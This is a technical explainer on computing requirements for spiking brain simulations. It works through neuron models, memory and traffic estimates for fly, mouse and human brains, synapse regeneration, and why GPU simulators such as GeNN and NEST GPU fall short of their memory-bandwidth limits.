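# Neuromorphic and Specialized Hardware for Large Brain Simulations

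## What a spiking brain simulation asks of a computer

A spiking brain simulation is a computer model of all or part of a brain in which model neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. Neuroscientists use these models to study how a brain's activity arises from its wiring. Some researchers also hope to run a working copy of a particular brain one day, a goal known as whole brain emulation. The models run on ordinary processors, on graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips made for AI, and on neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips structured like a network of spiking neurons. How well each machine suits the job depends on the work involved, which is mostly moving small pieces of data around, with little arithmetic.

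### Neurons, spikes and synapses

*Neuronal Dynamics*, the textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a neuron into three parts. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body sums them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output away. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about −65 millivolts (mV) relative to its surroundings, and incoming signals raise or lower it. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so only their number and timing carry information. A program can therefore record each spike as the neuron's identity and a time.

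A synapse is the contact from one neuron to another. A spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lowers it if the synapse is inhibitory. A single excitatory spike adds around 1 millivolt (mV), and the firing threshold is 20 to 30 mV above rest, so some 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive within a short window before the neuron fires. A simulation stores each synapse as a target, a weight (how much the spike changes the voltage) and a delay (how long the spike takes to have its effect). Delays range from under 0.1 milliseconds (ms) to over 10 ms depending on distance, according to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021). In living tissue, activity also changes the weights and the wiring, a process called plasticity that many large simulations leave out.

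The computing load depends on how many synapses each neuron has and how often it fires. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, often more than ten thousand. Knight, Komissarov and Nowotny (2021), in *PyGeNN*, put the average firing rate in the cortex at about 3 spikes per second. In a simulation with 0.1 ms steps, a neuron firing at that rate spikes about once every 3,300 steps, and each spike must then be delivered to thousands of other neurons.

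### One neuron, step by step

Most large simulations use point neurons, which have no spatial extent. (Multi-compartment neurons, which divide the cell into segments with separate voltages, need far more arithmetic.) The usual point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. In the form given by van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, it consists of two equations and a rule:

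τₘ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I

τₛ · dI/dt = −I, and I jumps by J whenever a spike of weight J arrives

If V reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and V returns to a reset value for a fixed time.

Here V is the membrane voltage, E its resting value, I the input current from the synapses and R the membrane resistance. In the first equation, V leaks back to E with a time constant τₘ when there is no input current. In the second, the current from each spike decays with a time constant τₛ. For a model of a small piece of cortex, van Albada's group set τₘ to 10 ms, τₛ to 0.5 ms, R to 40 megaohms, E and the reset value to −65 mV and the threshold to −50 mV. After a spike, the voltage stays clamped for 2 ms. A typical excitatory weight is 87.8 picoamperes (pA), and inhibitory weights are about four times as strong.

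Both equations are linear between spikes, so their exact solution over a step of 0.1 ms has fixed coefficients, which a program computes once and reuses. With V in millivolts and I in picoamperes they come to:

new (V − E) = 0.9900 · (V − E) + 0.000361 · I

new I = 0.8187 · I + the weights of newly arriving spikes

Suppose a neuron stands at −52 mV with no current when 30 excitatory spikes arrive together, which adds 30 × 87.8 = 2,634 pA. Without further input it goes through these steps:

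| Time (ms) | Current (pA) | Voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2,634 | −52.00 |
| 0.1 | 2,157 | −51.18 |
| 0.2 | 1,766 | −50.54 |
| 0.3 | 1,446 | −50.05 |
| 0.4 | 1,184 | −49.67, above threshold |

At 0.4 ms the neuron spikes, and the program sets its voltage to −65 mV and holds it there for the next 20 steps. Each step takes three multiplications, two additions and a comparison. The steps must be short because the synaptic current fades within half a millisecond, and a 1 ms step would miss it.

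### The simulation cycle

A large network does not fit on one processor core, so simulators spread the neurons over many cores, usually keeping each neuron's incoming synapses on the same core. Most simulators update all neurons in fixed time steps. The alternative is to update a neuron only when a spike reaches it. This has advantages in precision, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), but it makes computation and memory access irregular, which modern hardware handles badly.

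A time-stepped simulation repeats four phases, which Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, call update, collocate, communicate and deliver. In the update phase, each core advances its own neurons, as in the table above, and notes which of them crossed the threshold. In the collocate phase, it packs the identities of those neurons into a compact buffer. The cores exchange these buffers in the communicate phase. In the deliver phase, each core looks up the synapses from the neurons identified in the buffers to its own neurons, and adds each synapse's weight to the target neuron's input buffer. The input buffer has one slot per future time step, so a delay of 1.5 ms puts the weight fifteen slots ahead. When the simulation reaches that step, the update phase adds the slot's accumulated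 weight to the neuron's current.

Each core can run on its own for as long as the shortest synaptic delay in the model, called the minimum delay, because no spike can take effect sooner. In the test network that Pronold's group used, all delays were 1.5 ms, so the cores needed to exchange spikes only once every fifteen steps. The cortical model described above has a more realistic spread of delays, some as short as 0.1 ms, so its cores must exchange spikes at every step, or 10,000 times per second of biological time. To run this model ten times faster than real time, a machine must complete all four phases of each step within 10 microseconds.

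The messages are also too small to use the network efficiently. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their average message held 357 bytes, but network links come close to full bandwidth only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. They bundled messages travelling in the same direction and took advantage of the longer delays. The average delay was about 76 steps, so most spikes could travel while the processors did other work, and only spikes due soon held up the cycle. These changes made the whole application 59 to 262 percent faster than a version built on standard communication routines.

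### Why delivery costs more than updating

Delivering spikes across synapses demands more of the computer than solving the neuron equations, and counts from the same cortical model show why. The model, now the field's standard benchmark, has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, each the delivery of one spike across one synapse, in ten seconds of biological time. Over 100,000 time steps, that averages about 25 spikes and 96,000 synaptic events per step.

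Each step involves 77,000 neuron updates and 96,000 deliveries, and each delivery is a single addition. Updating takes more arithmetic, but delivery is the heavier phase because of how it uses memory. The neuron states lie side by side in memory and the program reads them in the same order every time, so the hardware can fetch them in advance and process several at once. Delivery uses only about one in three thousand of the stored synapses in a given step, a different selection each time, and they point to neurons scattered across the target buffers. For every few bytes it fetches, the processor does one addition and writes the result somewhere else. Caches, the small fast memories that keep recently used data close to a core, help little because a synapse comes up again only after thousands of steps.

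Adding cores can make this worse, because spreading a network over more cores leaves fewer of each neuron's targets on any one core and shortens the runs of neighbouring data. Pronold and colleagues saw this effect in NEST, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. When they went from 2 to 512 parallel processes with the same number of neurons per process, the update time did not change, but the original code's delivery time nearly quadrupled. They recovered part of the loss by requesting data before it was needed and overlapping memory accesses with computation, which cut the simulation time by up to half. Beyond 512 processes, exchanging spikes took increasingly long, and delivery's share of the simulation time fell below half. The balance between the phases therefore depends on the size of the machine as well as on the model.

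The balance also shifts with network size. The work of updating grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. For the transfer of spikes, *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* gives the work per step as proportional to f · Δt · p · N², where f is the firing rate, Δt the time step and p the probability that two neurons are connected. This quadratic growth holds only while p stays constant. van Albada and colleagues point out that about half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from within the square millimetre around it, so models larger than this have only moderately more synapses per neuron. Beyond that size, p falls as N rises, and spike traffic grows roughly in proportion to N.

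AI accelerators are built for a different pattern. Training or running an artificial neural network consists largely of multiplying dense matrices, in which nearly every entry matters. The data arrive in order, and the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it. If the cortical model's connections were written as a matrix of 77,169 rows and columns, each step would process about 6 billion entries to obtain 96,000 useful additions, or one in 62,000, and the matrix would still not represent the delays. Simulators for AI chips therefore store only the synapses that exist, which leaves most of the matrix hardware unused. On Graphcore's IPU, a chip designed for machine learning, Schöfmann and colleagues found that delivery took the most time because the additions go to unpredictable addresses and the chip has to perform them one at a time. The IPU was still fast because every core has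 its own block of on-chip memory (SRAM), which it can access in six clock cycles regardless of the order of the requests.

The run on LineShine shows the same mismatch on a supercomputer. It sustained 24.44 petaflops (quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second), about 1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Peak arithmetic rate is thus a poor guide to how fast a chip will simulate spiking neurons. The size and speed of its memory and the latency of its network are more informative, and designers of neuromorphic chips start with these. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019), for instance, describes a design that keeps the neuron states in on-chip memory, since every cycle needs them, and stores the bulkier synapses in external memory (DRAM), reading them only when a spike requires it.

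### Speed and scaling

The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which Senk and colleagues define as the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 0.05 means that the simulation runs twenty times faster than real time. The factor normally excludes the time taken to construct the network, which can be considerable. A robot controlled by a simulated network needs a factor of 1 or below. Studies of learning or development, which take hours to years in an animal, need a much lower one. In 2018, supercomputers still took tens of minutes to simulate one second of a brain-scale network. The corresponding measure for power consumption is the energy per synaptic event.

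Two kinds of test measure how a simulator performs as hardware is added. A strong-scaling test keeps the model the same and adds processors, so ideally the computing time falls in proportion. A weak-scaling test enlarges the model along with the machine, and ideally the time stays constant. Good weak scaling shows that a machine can hold a bigger model, but not that it can run a given model faster. Albers, Pronold and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* that enlarging a neuronal network also changes its activity, so the runs in a weak-scaling series are not quite comparable. They recommend strong scaling on a model of natural size for finding the shortest possible computing time.

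Feng and colleagues report both weak and strong scaling. Their weak-scaling efficiency from 144 to 18,432 nodes was 91 percent, or 77 percent with start-up and shutdown included. In strong scaling, the full network kept 94 percent efficiency from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes. A network half the size dropped to 71 percent on the full set of nodes, because each node had too little computation left to overlap with the communication. Every model of fixed size eventually reaches this point, after which adding more of the same hardware gives little further speedup.

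### Simulation and emulation

The LineShine network had about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain (86 billion and 100 trillion), but it did not emulate one. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) borrowed the distinction between simulation and emulation from computer science. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of detail. A brain emulation in this sense starts from a scan of a particular brain and behaves in essentially the same way as the original, though perhaps at a different speed.

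*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it is missing. The report also ranks brain models along seven dimensions, including connectivity, plasticity and neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave). Connectivity, for example, ranges from random wiring to a complete and verified map of one brain's synapses.

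The LineShine network falls well short of these standards. Brain imaging determined the number of neurons in each small block of tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks, but the program drew the individual synapses, their weights and their delays at random. The weights never change, so the network cannot learn. A different random seed would produce a different network with the same statistics, and none of these networks would contain any person's memories.

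It is an open question whether leaky integrate-and-fire neurons could ever suffice for an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use an eleven-level scale of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions, on which spiking networks are level 4. An informal poll at their 2007 workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Level 5 adds ion channels and divides neurons into compartments, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments.

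Feng's group saved memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever a spike needed them. This worked only because the synapses were random and static. The measured wiring of a real brain can't be regenerated from a seed, so a machine would have to store it and update it as the brain learned. A brain-sized run is therefore good evidence that a machine can handle the neurons and the spike traffic, but much weaker evidence that it could hold an emulation.

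### The kinds of machine

GPUs and other AI accelerators run simulation software much as ordinary processors do, but with many more cores and faster memory. FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, let engineers build a custom simulator without manufacturing a new chip. SpiNNaker and its successor SpiNNaker2 link many small, low-power processors through a network designed to carry each spike to many targets. TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and Hala Point, a large system made of Loihi 2 chips, use digital circuits laid out around neurons and synapses, which saves energy but restricts the models they can run. BrainScaleS represents each neuron with an analog circuit whose voltage behaves like a neuron membrane's, but faster. Memristor arrays store each weight as the electrical resistance of a tiny device, so they read the synapse and add its current in the same place.

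## Estimating the memory and traffic a brain model needs

Before choosing among these machines, it helps to know how much memory a model takes up and how much data it moves. Two formulas give a first estimate:

memory = neurons × synapses per neuron × bytes per synapse

synaptic events per simulated second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate

The machine reads one stored synapse for each synaptic event, so multiplying events per simulated second by bytes per synapse gives the synapse data read per simulated second. Dividing that by the real-time factor gives the memory bandwidth needed to run at that speed.

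### The cortical microcircuit

For the cortical microcircuit, Schöfmann and colleagues assume 77,169 neurons with 3,880 synapses each, firing 3.2 times per second. A synapse takes 7 bytes on their machine: 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the identity of the target neuron. The estimate then runs:

- 77,169 × 3,880 = 299 million synapses
- 299 million × 7 bytes = 2.1 GB of memory
- 299 million × 3.2 = 960 million synaptic events per simulated second
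- 960 million × 7 bytes = 6.7 GB of synapse data read per simulated second

Running twenty times faster than real time therefore requires reading about 134 GB of synapse data per second. For each event, the simulator also reads and rewrites a 4-byte slot in the target's input buffer, which adds slightly more traffic than reading the synapses.

The memory formula counts only the synapses. Schöfmann's group ran the model on four IPUs with 5,888 cores in total, each with 639 kB of on-chip memory. By their equations, a core holds 14 neurons and about 54,000 synapses, which take 380 kB. A table for finding each sender's synapses takes another 72 kB, and the input buffers take 54 kB. The total of 506 kB per core, or 3.0 GB for the whole machine, is about 40 percent more than the formula gives.

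The allowance has to be larger on GPUs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports placing 2.53 billion synapses on each 64 GB GPU with NEST GPU, the GPU version of NEST, which is 25 bytes of available memory per synapse. It also reports fitting a model of the macaque visual cortex, with 24.2 billion synapses, onto eight of these GPUs, or 21 bytes per synapse. Some of that memory may have been unused, but 20 to 25 bytes is a safer figure than 7 for anyone planning to use such a simulator.

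### A fly, a mouse and a human

The same arithmetic works for whole brains, though the counts are less certain. The table uses 7 bytes per synapse and the microcircuit's firing rate throughout. That rate is only a placeholder outside the cortex, and the estimated traffic is proportional to it.

| Network | Synapses | Memory | Synaptic events per simulated second | Synapse data read per simulated second |
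|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | 299 million | 2.1 GB | 960 million | 6.7 GB |
| Fruit fly brain | 15.1 million | 106 MB | 48 million | 340 MB |
| Mouse neocortex | 88.7 billion | 620 GB | 280 billion | 2.0 TB |
| Human brain | 100 trillion | 700 TB | 320 trillion | 2.2 PB |

The fly is the only one of these animals with a complete connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections. Other papers report different totals because they count different things. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, start from 50 million synapses and merge those that link the same two neurons, which leaves 15 million connections. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of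 Drosophila* applies a threshold to the connections and keeps 2.7 million. At 7 bytes per synapse or connection, storing them takes between 19 and 350 MB, depending on the count used, so the fly model fits easily in a single GPU's memory.

Uneven wiring can still make a model need far more memory than estimated. A fly neuron has 108 outgoing connections on average, but one has 9,783. GeNN, a simulator for GPUs, stores synapses in a table with one row per sending neuron, and *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed* explains that every row is as long as the longest one. If the fly brain were a single population, this table would have 1.36 billion slots for 15.1 million connections and take up 9.5 GB, ninety times the estimate. Grouping neurons with similar numbers of connections into separate populations avoids most of this waste.

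*A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by a volume of 123.2 cubic millimetres, which gives 88.7 billion synapses in the neocortex. The whole mouse brain has about 75 million neurons, according to *Connectomes*. If each had as many synapses as a neuron in the microcircuit, the brain would have 290 billion synapses, and storing them would take 2 TB. That is probably too high, since many neurons outside the cortex have far fewer inputs, so a model of the mouse brain likely needs between 0.6 and 2 TB.

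The human estimate assumes 100 trillion synapses, the number in the LineShine simulation. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the usual count of 86 billion neurons is poorly justified and that the true number could be from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty affects the estimate less than the number of synapses does. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses, ten times as many, which would raise the memory to 7 PB.

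### What changes the bytes per synapse

Seven bytes is close to the minimum for a synapse that has its own weight and delay and never changes. Two bytes can identify the target only because each synapse is stored near it, among at most 65,536 local neurons. Identifying any one of 86 billion neurons would take 5 bytes.

Longer delays increase memory use in two ways. One byte can express a delay of up to 255 time steps, but the longest delay in the human-scale network of Feng and colleagues was 354 steps, so a stored delay would need a second byte. The input buffers also grow, because they must cover the longest delay. The microcircuit's buffers cover 60 steps. If they had to cover 354, each IPU core would need about 770 kB and the model would no longer fit on four IPUs.

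A simulation needs more memory if it includes the way many real synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds when used repeatedly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a common model of this, in which each synapse has a pool of resources that spikes deplete and that then recovers. Storing two variables of 4 bytes each, one for the resources left and one for the share that a spike releases, raises the memory per synapse from 7 to 15 bytes and the total for a human brain from 700 TB to 1.5 PB.

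Long-term learning mainly increases traffic. Under the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. The program must visit a synapse when either neuron fires, which doubles the microcircuit's 960 million visits per simulated second. It must also write the new weights back to memory. Because simulators usually sort synapses by sender, they need a second index to find a neuron's incoming synapses. The index adds 4 bytes per synapse, raising the total from 7 to 11.

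Learning that creates and removes synapses needs memory for changes in the wiring. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) describes a GeNN extension that stores one bit for every possible target of each sending neuron, to mark the pairs due for a change. These bits take 0.74 GB for the microcircuit if every population can rewire, but their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network of a million neurons with 3,880 synapses each would need 125 GB for the bits and only 27 GB for the synapses.

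Lower weight precision saves memory. Schöfmann's group found that the microcircuit still passed its statistical checks with 16-bit weights, which reduced the memory per synapse from 7 to 5 bytes and the model's total from 2.1 to 1.5 GB. The simulation ran no faster, because the IPU handles data in 32-bit words and realigning the shorter weights cancelled the gain. Low precision is riskier when synapses learn, because rounding can erase weight changes smaller than the smallest step.

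Synapses can also share storage when their weights take only a few distinct values. Wang's group reduced the fly's weights to 9 bits and, for each neuron, stored one entry for all the inputs with the same weight. The neuron with the most inputs then needed 165 entries instead of 10,356. This too depends on fixed weights, because synapses that share an entry can't learn separately.

### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

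Much larger savings are possible if the wiring is random. A program that draws synapses from a random number generator can regenerate them from the same seed instead of storing them. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) traces the idea back to 2008. Knight and Nowotny (2021) applied it to large models on GPUs under the name procedural connectivity. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports that they used it to run the macaque model on a single GPU, faster than a cluster of ordinary processors had. Storing the model's synapses at 7 bytes each would have taken about 170 GB.

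For a network in which any two neurons connect with a fixed probability p, the method works as follows:

1. When building the network, the program stores only the rule for each pair of populations: the probability p, the distributions of weights and delays, and a seed.
2. When a neuron spikes, the program combines its identity with the stored seed and restarts the random number generator from the result.
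3. The generator draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the program converts it into the distance to the next target: ln(u) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.
4. The generator draws that synapse's weight and delay, and the program adds the weight to the target's input buffer.
5. The program discards the synapse and repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the end of the target population.

Suppose p is 0.1 and the first three values of u are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The distances are 7, 3 and 16, so the spike goes to neurons 7, 10 and 26. Drawing distances takes three random numbers, whereas testing every candidate would take 26. The next time the neuron spikes, the generator restarts from the same point and produces the same three targets, with the same weights and delays.

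The method regenerates synapses by computation instead of storing them, which suits hardware with spare computing capacity. Feng's group tested it on 144 nodes of LineShine, using part of their human-scale network. A more compact index first cut memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses then cut it to 22 percent. Most of the remaining memory held the index of which rules apply to which senders. The group generated the random numbers on the processors' matrix units, with a negligible effect on running time.

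Regeneration works because a static random network contains no information beyond its rules and its seed. Once synapses learn, each weight depends on the history of two particular neurons, so the program has to store the weight. It could still regenerate the targets and delays as long as the wiring stays fixed, but the weights account for 4 of the 7 bytes. A human brain with learning synapses would need at least 400 TB for its weights at 32-bit precision, or 200 TB at 16-bit.

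Even that reduction in memory isn't possible for a measured brain, because a 64-bit seed can select only one of 2⁶⁴ networks, and the chance that any of them matches a particular fly's 15.1 million connections is practically zero. A compression scheme could exploit regularities in real wiring, but general rules leave out the differences between individual brains of the same species. Whole brain emulation depends on those differences, so its memory estimate has to include stored synapses, whether in ordinary memory or in denser devices such as memristors.

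Software for this case is less developed than software for random networks. Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete connectomes from file and rewiring across several GPUs as future work for NEST GPU.

### Memory and communication limit mammalian models more than arithmetic does

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian-scale simulation are now memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, ahead of processing power. They note that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. The US supercomputer El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

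The formulas above support their conclusion for point neurons. Updating 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, at six operations each, takes about 5.2 quadrillion operations, and the 320 trillion synaptic events add little. Running this in real time would take about 0.3 percent of El Capitan's measured 1.74 exaflops. The synapses would fill 13 percent of its 5.4 PB of fast memory at 7 bytes each, and nearly half at the 25 bytes NEST GPU uses. A model with 10¹⁵ synapses would not fit even at 7 bytes each.

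Interconnect traffic depends on how the neurons are spread over the machine. At 3.2 spikes per second per neuron, a human brain emits about 275 billion spikes per simulated second. If each spike travelled to one other node as a 4-byte number, the network would carry 1.1 TB per simulated second. If each of a neuron's roughly 1,160 targets sat on a different node, the traffic would be 1.3 PB. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same node keeps traffic nearer the lower figure, but the brain's long-range connections limit how much this helps.

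With more detailed neurons, arithmetic again matters more relative to memory and traffic. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap put the requirement for a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli's group also estimated that a human brain modelled with five-compartment neurons and short-term synaptic plasticity would need a cluster close in size to the largest now used for AI. Those estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so the modelled brain could not form new memories. The main barrier to emulation may be a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research.

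## Simulating on GPUs and other AI accelerators

By the estimates above, a GPU that reads 1 TB per second from its memory needs about 7 milliseconds to read the synapse data for one simulated second of the cortical microcircuit. If reading this data were the only step that took time, the GPU would run the model 150 times faster than real time. The best GPU result in the October 2026 comparison by Schöfmann and colleagues is only 3.7 times faster than real time. Most of the gap comes from the way a GPU organises its work, and chips with memory beside each core avoid part of this problem.

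### One time step on a GPU

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units but far fewer circuits for issuing instructions. It therefore runs its threads, or strands of a program, in bundles of 32 that execute the same instruction on different data. When the threads in a bundle access neighbouring addresses, the memory controller merges their requests into one transfer. While one bundle waits for data, the hardware switches to another. A program runs well if its data are stored in order and enough bundles are always ready to run.

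Neuron updates suit the GPU's design. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed* explains that GeNN gives each neuron its own thread. The thread reads the neuron's voltage and current, computes the new values and writes them back. A bundle of 32 threads reads the same 4-byte variable for 32 neighbouring neurons at the same moment, so a single 128-byte transfer serves the whole bundle. If a neuron crosses the threshold, its thread adds the neuron's number to a short list in fast memory that nearby threads share. The program then merges these lists into one record of all the spikes in that step.

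Delivering the spikes takes more thought. One thread per spike would leave the GPU almost idle, because the whole microcircuit emits only about 25 spikes per step. GeNN instead spreads its threads over the synapses. Its synapse table has one row per sending neuron, and each thread looks after one column:

1. The threads read the list of neurons that spiked and the lengths of their rows.
2. For the first neuron on the list, each thread reads the synapse in its own column: a target, a weight and a delay. Neighbouring threads read neighbouring entries, so the transfers merge.
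3. Each thread adds the weight to the target's input buffer, in the slot that the delay points to.
4. The threads move on to the next neuron on the list.

In a population of 10,000 neurons that fire ten times per second, about ten spike in each time step. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, this scheme uses 1,000 threads instead of ten.

In the third step, two threads may try to add to the same slot at the same moment. If both read the old value before either writes, one of the two weights is lost. The program prevents this with atomic additions, in which the hardware reads, adds and writes as one indivisible operation while the second thread waits. The order of the additions varies from run to run, which changes the rounding, so two runs with the same random seed can produce different individual spikes. Even so, GeNN's activity statistics differed from those of a high-precision NEST run by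 about as much as NEST's own statistics differ between seeds.

### GeNN and NEST GPU

GeNN and NEST GPU, the two GPU simulators with the most published results on the microcircuit, differ mainly in when they produce the program that the GPU runs. Yavuz, Turner and Nowotny (2016) introduced GeNN as a code generator. The user writes the neuron's equations, threshold condition and reset rule as short fragments of code, and GeNN builds a complete GPU program around them and compiles it. They measured a 200-fold speedup over a single processor core for a million neurons with explicit ion channels. This comparison favors the GPU, since a server has dozens of cores, and the speedup differed for other models.

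NEST GPU is a library of ready-made neuron and synapse types. When the script runs, it builds the network from Python commands that closely resemble NEST's. Its developers wanted GPU speed without making researchers give up the interface they already used, according to *Building on models*.

GeNN and NEST GPU also handle delays differently. GeNN delivers a spike to all its targets at once, and the input buffers hold each weight until it is due. NEST GPU keeps the spike in a queue and delivers it to each target when the delay has passed. *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2021) describes a queue for each neuron, with its outgoing synapses sorted into groups of equal delay. For example, a neuron might have synapses with delays of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 ms in a simulation with 0.1 ms steps. Its spike enters the queue with an age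 of zero, and the age rises by one in each step. The program delivers the spike to the first group at age 5, the second at age 10 and the third at age 15, then removes it from the queue. The queue entry holds only the spike's age, the number of the next group and a count for repeated spikes, so managing delays requires few accesses to the GPU's slow main memory.

The table gives real-time factors for the microcircuit. The 2021 figures come from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from the review by Senk and colleagues.

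| GPU | Year of test | GeNN | NEST GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla V100 | 2021 | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2021 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| RTX 4090 | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

NEST GPU was faster on a single GPU in 2021, and GeNN was faster in 2023, after both simulators had changed. GeNN also did more work in the 2023 test, because it generated random background spikes for every neuron while NEST GPU supplied a constant current. Since the faster simulator differed between the two tests, single-GPU speed is a weak reason to prefer either.

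GeNN is the natural choice for a model with its own neuron equations or learning rule, since the user can write these directly in a Python script, whereas adding a neuron type to NEST GPU means editing the library's source code. For static random networks, GeNN can also save memory by regenerating synapses as needed instead of storing them.

NEST GPU is the better choice for someone who already has a NEST script, or whose network has stored synapses and needs several GPUs. GeNN can use several GPUs to train spiking networks for machine learning, but for brain simulation its developers have concentrated on a single GPU. NEST GPU also has a solver that shortens its internal steps when a neuron's voltage changes fast, which helps with neuron models that have no exact solution. With this solver, a million such neurons with a billion synapses took about 70 seconds per simulated second, while NEST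 took 30 times as long on an eight-core desktop processor.

Set-up time matters to anyone who runs many short simulations. In the 2021 tests, GeNN took 50 seconds to generate code for the microcircuit, 21 seconds to compile it and less than a second to initialise the network. Any change to the model's parameters required generating and compiling the code again. NEST GPU needed no compilation but took 40 seconds to build the network, because it assembled the connections in the host computer's memory and then copied them to the GPU. Later versions build the network directly on the GPU.

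A GPU may not be worth using for small networks. *Spark* (2026) reports tests with about 10,000 neurons per population in which Brian2CUDA, a GPU version of the Brian simulator, ran slower than every CPU version.

### What keeps GPUs below ten times real time

The 7 milliseconds estimated above covers only reading the synapses, in perfect order. A GPU also has to read and write the state of every neuron in every step. Each neuron's voltage, current and refractory counter take 12 bytes, so reading and writing them moves 24 bytes per step. For 77,169 neurons and 10,000 steps, that comes to 18.5 GB per simulated second, nearly three times the synapse data.

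Scattered memory access adds more traffic, because NVIDIA's GPUs move data in pieces of at least 32 bytes. Adding a weight to a 4-byte slot can therefore move 32 bytes in and 32 bytes out, which comes to 61 GB for 960 million synaptic events. The three kinds of traffic total about 87 GB per simulated second. Moving that much data at 1 TB per second would take 87 milliseconds, limiting the model to between eleven and twelve times faster than real time. This estimate is pessimistic, because a recent GPU can keep much of the neuron state and many of the input buffers in its cache. Yet the RTX 4090, which has about that bandwidth, took 272 milliseconds, so something other than bandwidth must account for most of the time.

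Part of it is launch latency. A kernel is a piece of GPU program that the host processor starts, or launches. Every neuron must finish updating before delivery begins, and the usual way to make sure of this is to let one kernel end before launching the next. Senk and colleagues count four launches per step when GeNN runs the microcircuit. Each takes at least 2.5 microseconds, a minimum measured on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server from the V100's generation. The arithmetic is short:

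- 4 launches × 2.5 microseconds = 10 microseconds per step
- 10 microseconds × 10,000 steps = 0.1 seconds per simulated second

GeNN therefore could not run the model more than about ten times faster than real time, even if the kernels themselves took no time. A whole step takes 27 microseconds on the RTX 4090, and kernel launches take up more than a third of that if they are no faster than on the DGX-1.

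The GPU probably spends much of the remaining time waiting for memory. A thread has to read the list of spikes to find the right row, then read the row to find which slot to add to. Each of these reads can take hundreds of clock cycles. A GPU hides such delays by switching to other bundles of threads, but with only 96,000 synaptic events per step, it soon runs out of useful work.

Results from older cards fit this explanation. The V100 has 3.1 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the K40c, and 3.5 times the peak arithmetic speed, but it ran the microcircuit only about twice as fast. A network of 112,500 neurons with learning synapses, which gives the GPU much more to do in each step, ran over ten times faster on the V100. A microcircuit a quarter of the normal size gives the GPU less to do, and kernel launches and copying spikes to the host took 65 to 90 percent of the time on three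 desktop GPUs. Knight and colleagues later removed much of the copying by letting GeNN collect recorded spikes in GPU memory.

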